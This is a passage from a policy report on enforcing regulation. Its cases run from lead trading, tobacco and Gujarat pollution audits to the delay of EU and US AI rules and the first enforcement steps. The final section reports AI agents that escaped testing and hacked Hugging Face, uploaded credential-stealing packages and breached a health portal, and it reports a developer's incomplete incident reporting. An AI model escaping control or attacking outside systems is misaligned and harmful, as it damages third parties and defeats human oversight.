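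Refiners could also trade lead credits. One that made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon would use 20 million grams less than the limit allowed, and could sell that amount as credits to a refiner that found the limit harder to meet. Trading made compliance cheaper without raising total lead use, and refiners that moved quickly could earn money from it. By 1985 more than half of refineries were trading.

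In March 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon that July and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refiners could save credits earned in 1985 and use them until the end of 1987. The agency estimated the cost for 1986 at about $600 million and the benefits at $1.9 billion, not counting the effect of lead on adults' blood pressure. By about 1990, average blood lead was 78% lower than in the late 1970s, although the removal of lead from food cans and paint also helped.

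Under trading, a dishonest company could sell credits it had never earned. Federal auditors criticised the EPA in 1986 for checking the reports too slowly. The agency at least had a second source of information, because the few companies that made lead additives had to report their sales.

### The states against the cigarette companies

Federal regulation of tobacco had stalled by the late 1990s. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that power. In June 1998 a tobacco bill died in the Senate after the industry spent about $40 million on advertising against it.

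Smokers who sued had done no better. Over four decades they brought hundreds of cases, and the companies usually won by arguing that smokers had chosen to take the risk. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. He argued that the state, unlike the smokers, had not chosen to take the risk. Mississippi's governor went to court to stop him and lost.

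Other states followed, many hiring private law firms that would be paid only if they won. Leaked and subpoenaed documents showed that the companies knew far more about nicotine and disease than they had admitted. In 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, settled with several states, and it later handed over documents. This broke the industry's united front, much as Google's separate deal did over Canada's news law.

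After four states had settled on their own, the largest tobacco companies reached an agreement with the other 46 in November 1998. They promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stopped using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and closed the industry's main lobbying group. The companies had persuaded the Senate to drop a bill, but they could not get the lawsuits dropped because more than 40 attorneys general, each elected or appointed separately, had brought them.

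The tobacco settlement was only a partial defeat for the companies. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once, so smokers paid much of the cost and shareholders lost less than the headline figure. The states also gave up their claims. But higher prices reduce smoking, especially among the young, so public health probably gained.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Unlike the first three cases, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. In the mid-1990s the state's pollution control board had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, based on three visits. Each plant in the experiment would ordinarily choose and pay its own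 private auditor.

The auditors had a reason to please the plants that paid them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board was not following up on them, but lost the case.

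Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different system, as reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old rules.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
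2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%.

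Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract better ones. It is harder to say which part of the reform mattered most, because the plants received all the parts together. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

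The effect on pollution was less clear. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the fall at 28%. The fall was nearly all in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also enlarge the estimated effect, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

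The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. They improved because the board punished them most severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's power. For pollution just above the limit, fewer than 10% of responses were that severe. In Becker's terms, honest audits raised the probability of detection for every plant, but only the dirtiest faced a penalty large enough to justify cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

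In 2015 the board extended random assignment to the whole state. Software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors have any choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. Other places may find this harder to copy, because 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, attributes the reform partly to Gujarat's court-supervised regulation, its active citizens, and agreement even among industry and auditors that the old system did not work.

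### More inspections, chosen at random

The same researchers also tested whether more frequent inspections would strengthen enforcement in Gujarat during the same period. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a sample of 960 heavily polluting plants, of which 481 received extra inspections and 479 did not. The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, bringing it up to the legal minimum. Officials could not choose which plants received them.

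Compliance rose only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest.

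The researchers then built a model of how the board chose its targets. In their simulations, inspections that officials assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That ratio depends partly on the model, but the experiment alone showed that the extra visits had a weak effect. The board targeted its inspections this well despite having poor information about which plants polluted, and better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

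These findings support letting officials decide which plants to inspect rather than holding them to a fixed schedule. They are consistent with the auditor experiment, which randomized who checked each plant but not which plants were checked. Officials can have this discretion as long as plants cannot choose their own auditors. The result might differ in an agency whose officials used their discretion to protect friends.

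### Five features and their costs

| Feature | Steamboats, 1852 | Leaded petrol | Tobacco | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent enforcers | No | Partly: courts and Congress restrained the EPA | Yes: the states | Yes: board, court and colleges |
| A standard that is easy to measure | Yes: boiler pressure | Yes: grams per gallon | Partly: advertising bans | Yes: pollution readings |
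| Checkers not paid by the firm they check | Yes | Partly: refiners reported on themselves | No auditors involved | Yes |
| Firms that gain from the rule | Yes: western owners | Yes: large refiners | Partly: companies that settled | Little sign of any |
| A disaster that kept attention high | Yes | No: health studies | No: leaked documents | No: court supervision |

A few successes cannot show that these features caused success, because the same features may be just as common among failures. American mine safety had government-paid inspectors, detailed standards and three disasters in 2006, yet its strongest sanction was still unused when the Upper Big Branch mine exploded. A fairer test would list rules on the day they passed and then track what happened to all of them. Of these cases, only Gujarat's auditor reform had a randomly chosen comparison group, and that experiment lasted two years.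 The features are still worth having where they could plausibly work, but each has drawbacks.

**Having several independent enforcers** makes it harder to capture or intimidate all of them. But they can also contradict one another, duplicate work or wait for someone else to act, and a higher level of government can remove them through preemption. The tobacco settlement also gave Philip Morris structural power over the states that had sued it, because their settlement income depended on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered the company to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and dozens of them asked for a smaller bond.

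**A measurable standard** leaves less to argue about, but firms can meet it without reducing the danger. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to use their full emissions controls only during official tests. The 1852 Act regulated boilers in detail but said little about how crews used them, so captains could go on racing. Officials can also choose the wrong technical fix. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how steamboat engineers revolted against a safety device that the Treasury introduced under the Act.

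**Auditors whom the audited firm does not pay** are freer to report bad news, and outside auditors of AI companies need the same independence. Someone still has to pay them, and the Gujarat researchers paid almost twice the going rate. A randomly assigned auditor may also have to spend months learning a complicated business, so longer assignments may suit some industries better. Publicly funded inspection can fail too, as it did when government inspectors failed to stop the *Sultana*.

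India's national audit rules show how easily part of a reform can be lost. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the rules in August 2025. They require random assignment but leave the amount and payment of fees to later guidelines. They also refer to audits assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary published by Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

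Firms that gain from a rule will defend it with money and expertise that the public lacks. They may also shape it to keep competitors out, as Stigler would expect. After the tobacco settlement, states passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the agreement to pay into special accounts, which reduced the price advantage of small brands. Firms support a rule only while it is profitable, so an agency that relies on their support may lose it when the market changes.

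A disaster can overcome an industry's usual advantage, but only after people have died, and legislators in a hurry tend to address the accident they have just seen. Congress passed the 1852 Steamboat Act 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River, killing at least 70 people, many of them wealthy or prominent. More deaths do not necessarily bring a faster response. The *Sultana* disaster killed more than 20 times as many people, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps, but it happened less than two weeks after President Lincoln's assassination, and Congress took almost six years to respond.

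## AI rules changed before they were enforced, 2024 to 2026

Few AI rules have been in force long enough to produce the kind of evidence that supports the rules on steamboat boilers and leaded petrol. Between 2024 and 2026, governments in Europe and the United States postponed, narrowed or withdrew many of the best-known AI rules before any regulator had penalised a company under them, and often before they had taken effect.

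### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. It bans a few uses of AI, sets separate rules for general-purpose models, and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps decide who receives public benefits, as well as AI used to keep products such as lifts and medical devices safe. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products.

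On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, published a letter asking for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI rules, Euronews (2025) reported. A European Commission spokesman answered the next day that "there is no stop the clock", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025), but the Commission proposed a delay less than five months later.

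The European Parliament approved the resulting amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

| Part of the AI Act | Original rule | After the amendment |
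|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The Act's own high-risk duties | The Commission must write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
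| Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk after all | Full entry in a public database | Shorter entry |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Same dates |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that generate them, from 2 December 2026 |

The new ban followed a scandal in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated pornographic images that users shared on X. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. It strengthened the Act in places, but most of its changes reduced or delayed what companies have to do.

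The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Regulators presume that a company following one of these standards meets the corresponding duty in the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, two months after the rules were originally due to start. The others were still in development. Several member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

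These are good reasons to expect that August 2026 would have gone badly. Companies could have complied without the standards, which are voluntary, but each would have had to work out what the Act's general wording required and hope that a regulator agreed. Small companies would have found this hardest.

Critics accept that the standards were late but dispute the remedy. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine rights organisations, argues that the Commission should have supplied guidance and money for the authorities instead of reopening the law. It also objects that the Commission consulted industry heavily and produced no robust impact assessment. Its main objection is that if companies can get a law rewritten between its adoption and its start date, they have a reason to try this with every law they dislike.

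The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect, until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a job-applicant screening program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting those duties. The original Act had this exemption too, but the later date gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

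Late standards do not explain the rest of the amendment. A provider that decides its own product is not high-risk no longer has to state its reasons in the public database or list the countries where it sells the product. Neither task required a technical standard. EDRi attributes the special treatment of machinery to intense pressure from industry and the German government. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, puts more weight on American technology companies and Washington's tariff threats.

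*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, traces large technology companies' influence on the Commission's proposals. By Carpenter and Moss's test, a match between an industry's requests and the final text is only part of the proof, since European manufacturers and several governments wanted similar changes. The most reasonable reading is that missing standards justified some delay, but industry pressure better explains the cuts to duties that could have started on time.

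*EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, notes that stricter rules for AI in credit scoring, healthcare access and insurance pricing remain in the Act. The legal scholar Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment's changes were cosmetic and only bought time. If she is right, companies will have the same complaints in late 2027, and a second postponement will look attractive.

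### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. The law covered high-risk systems, which are those used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required companies that developed or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment based on traits such as race or sex. It also required companies using the systems to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' effects every year.

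Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI law while expressing "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. Almost immediately, he promised in a letter to revise it, along with the bill's main sponsor and Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would enforce it. They cited the technology industry's concerns, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. Talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed twice in 2025, so the legislature moved the law's start date from February to June 2026.

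On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but excused discrimination meant to increase diversity. In a filing on 24 April, the parties told the court that Weiser would not enforce the law against xAI for the time being (The Gazette, 2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement three days later, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

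The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, in less than two weeks, by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the 2024 law never took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk management programmes and the yearly assessments. From January 2027, companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and give them a way to appeal. Contracts can no longer protect a company from paying for discrimination that its own use of the technology caused, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*.

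Work on the compromise began well before xAI and the Justice Department went to court. Polis had already appointed the working group of businesses, unions and lawyers that drafted it, and one legislator complained that agreeing on the bill had taken six months. The lawsuit probably made a third failure in the talks less likely, because it could have left Colorado with no law at all.

Opinions differ on how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes. A coalition of unions and consumer groups called it a good first step. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative who voted for it, said it did nowhere near enough, because people still won't know how the systems that judge them work. This matters for enforcement because an applicant who receives a notice and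 appeals may get one decision corrected, but only someone who reviews many decisions can tell whether a system discriminates. The new law no longer requires companies to do such a review every year.

Weiser's department published draft rules in October 2026 and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, replied that the promise would not be binding. Its letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asks for at least twelve months after the final rules before the first duties take effect or, failing that, a policy of restraint written into the rules. xAI can resume its lawsuit within 28 days of the final rules.

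### California and New York

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 but did not become law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill.

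Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that could be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice and, exactly a year after the veto, signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, describe the risks of new models, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or ban the release of dangerous models.

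New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, complaining in her signing memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

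| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
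| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
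| Start | Never | January 2026 | 90 days after signing | January 2027 |

The penalties were cut much more than the duties. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $500 million on computing power could have faced a first penalty of up to $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. For the smallest company covered by SB 53's main duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York cut both of its maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). In Becker's terms, the chance of a penalty would have to rise tenfold to keep the expected penalty the same.

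Legislators saved part of the bill by strengthening the governor's proposal before she signed it (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline and gives New York's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules, so a violation may be more likely to come to light there than in California. Matching the two states' laws also saves companies from following two sets of definitions, which was a good reason to adopt the same revenue threshold. But the higher fines would not have made it harder for companies to follow one set of duties.

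### Federal attempts to displace state laws

After states began passing AI laws, the technology industry's supporters in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected that Congress was offering no federal protection in exchange. The Senate's version pressed states to comply by tying federal broadband money to the ban.

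On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, then voted for removal. Many of these 99 senators still wanted a national standard. An attempt to add similar wording to a defence bill that autumn also failed.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026. But a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone.

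The order had produced little by the following spring. In late April 2026 the Commerce Department had still not published its list, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Colorado case appears to have been the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Even in that case, the Justice Department relied on the Constitution's equal protection clause, which has nothing to do with conflicting state rules. In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still named Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

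Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule less than two weeks later. The order may still have discouraged other states from legislating, but that would be hard to detect because there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

### Testing models before release

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make frontier developers report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. Republicans promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute that Biden's government had set up to test models survived under a new name, but it had to rely on voluntary agreements with companies.

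By May 2026 Trump's officials had drafted an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced AI models for up to 90 days before release. The White House asked the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), writing in Lawfare, remark that the draft claimed no mandatory authority and still could not survive "a few last-minute calls". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were among those who lobbied against it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump said he worried that the order would weaken America's lead over China.

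Trump signed a version of the testing order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, despite early reports that he had dropped it. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the maximum review had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Under the signed text, the order also cannot be read as the basis for any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, according to UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*.

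The timing suggests that the calls caused the postponement, and probably the shorter review. The government lost less than the headlines implied, since a company could have refused a 90-day review as freely as a 30-day one. However, 30 days may be too short to find a dangerous ability in a new model, even when its developer cooperates.

### Chip export rules

Export controls affect frontier AI indirectly, by limiting who can buy the chips developers need. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced American chips freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other adversaries remained largely barred from buying them. Nvidia, the main manufacturer, publicly attacked the rule, and governments in the middle group resented their ranking.

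Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Until a formal notice of rescission followed, this was selective non-enforcement, much like the Treasury's treatment of the law requiring companies to report who owns them.

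The US government tightened its chip controls on China in April 2025, then loosened them in stages. The April change required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just within the earlier limits. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. A January 2026 rule then let officials approve H200 exports case by case, subject to conditions such as testing in the United States and a cap on the number sold. Exporters still needed a licence, and Nvidia's newest chips still could not be sold to China.

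Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Opponents replied that computing power was what China's developers lacked most. Taking a quarter of the proceeds also gives the government a financial reason to approve more exports, just as American states came to depend on cigarette sales after the tobacco settlement.

### What survived

Eight measures changed, including two that were only drafts, SB 1047 and the May 2026 testing order. Several changed in more than one way, so the table sorts them by their most important change.

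| Main change | Measure | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement | EU duties for high-risk AI | Most duties, with later dates and some cuts |
| Dilution | RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports, with fines 90% lower |
| Dilution | Limits on chip sales to China | Licensing, with more powerful chips eligible |
| Dilution | Draft order on testing models | A voluntary review of up to 30 days |
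| Replacement | Colorado's 2024 law | Notices and appeals |
| Replacement | SB 1047 | Safety plans and incident reports, through SB 53 |
| Repeal | 2023 executive order | No duty to report, but the testing institute continued |
| Repeal | Worldwide chip rule of January 2025 | Nothing of its country limits |

Six of the eight measures survived in some form, including every one that a legislature had passed, even the vetoed SB 1047. The other two came from a president's administration, and his successor could undo them without a vote in Congress. This pattern fits Ragusa's finding that outright repeal of a statute is hard, though eight cases are too few to prove much. Three of the six surviving measures have not yet been tested, because the Colorado and New York laws start on 1 January 2027 and the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027.

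## The first enforcement of frontier AI rules

The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 both took effect on schedule, and their enforcers have had some months to use them. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine under either law. An incident in July 2026 prompted much of what enforcers did do. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

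None of the steps in the table is a sanction.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| June to October | Florida, then eight other states, sue OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users | Lawsuits |
| 24 August | The AI Office questions providers of general-purpose models | Formal request for information |
| End of September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Binding demand for evidence |
| By mid-October | The EU looks into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry |
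| 12 November | Four advocacy groups sue five AI companies | Private lawsuit |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the July break-in | Lawsuit |

### The AI Office's first requests

For the first year that the EU's duties applied to general-purpose models, the AI Office could advise companies but not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, require access to models, evaluate them, and restrict or recall them. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing an information request can bring a fine by itself.

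The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers under the Act, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He saw the process at first hand, but he also has a commercial interest in companies taking it seriously. Companies with the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on other companies' models.

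Mätzler describes the Office as very cooperative before August. In the enforcement pyramid, a request for information is one step above advice. It requires a company to give a written account, which the Office can later check against a whistleblower's report or its own tests.

The unit that would run those tests had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a request. The AI Office has other employees who can read documents and manage cases, and the experience of American mine inspectors suggests that expertise matters as much as the number of staff. But testing a frontier model can take a specialist team weeks, so the unit will have to choose which models to examine closely.

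By mid-October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This was the first reported inquiry into particular incidents, and came seven weeks after the general requests had gone out. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, which is a difficulty for the inquiry but was not for the requests.

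### Whether the AI Act covers a company's own tests

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this definition for finished AI systems, such as hiring software, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

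*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, applies the Act to the July break-in. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face does not yet count as critical infrastructure under EU law. The only remaining ground for reporting is harm to property, which in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report anything.

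The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents and mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which implies that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act, requires a report whenever a model directly or indirectly contributes to such a breach. OpenAI signed the code. Neither document binds a court, but a court might accept the Commission's reading because the reporting duty would otherwise not cover many of the dangers it is meant to reveal.

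The other uncertainty is which models the Act covers. Broadly, it applies to models a company has placed on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI says it did not intend to release. Some lawyers argue that a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement has to wait until launch. That argument does not cover a model the company never meant to release.

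LawAI uses the facts of the case to get around this problem. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If Sol's involvement triggered the duty to report, a report that left out the internal model would hardly have been complete. This reading is sensible, but it depends on the coincidence that a released model was also involved. If the next incident involves only unreleased models, the company will have a much better argument that it need not report.

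No court has had to settle these questions, because OpenAI reported the July break-in to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of software packages with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported the July incident but not the May one. Publicity may also explain it, since the victim of the July attack had already noticed it and OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet.

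The think tank wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by a model count, and to extend reporting to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also proposes protecting companies that report from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. *Profitable Misconduct* identified a risk in rewarding self-reporting, so this protection should cover only the report, not the conduct behind it. Still, the AI Office cannot investigate incidents it never hears about, and so far companies know far more than it does about their own tests.

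### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already opened a formal investigation when he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company seven weeks later. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state is also seeking civil penalties.

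The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing the usual protections from models it knew to be dangerous and testing them, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet it allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

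If that last allegation is true, California has had the same trouble as the regulators who depended on Boeing, since the company holds most of the evidence. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get that evidence, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and punish it for refusing. EU law also lets the AI Office share incident information with American regulators, so a report filed in the EU could help California.

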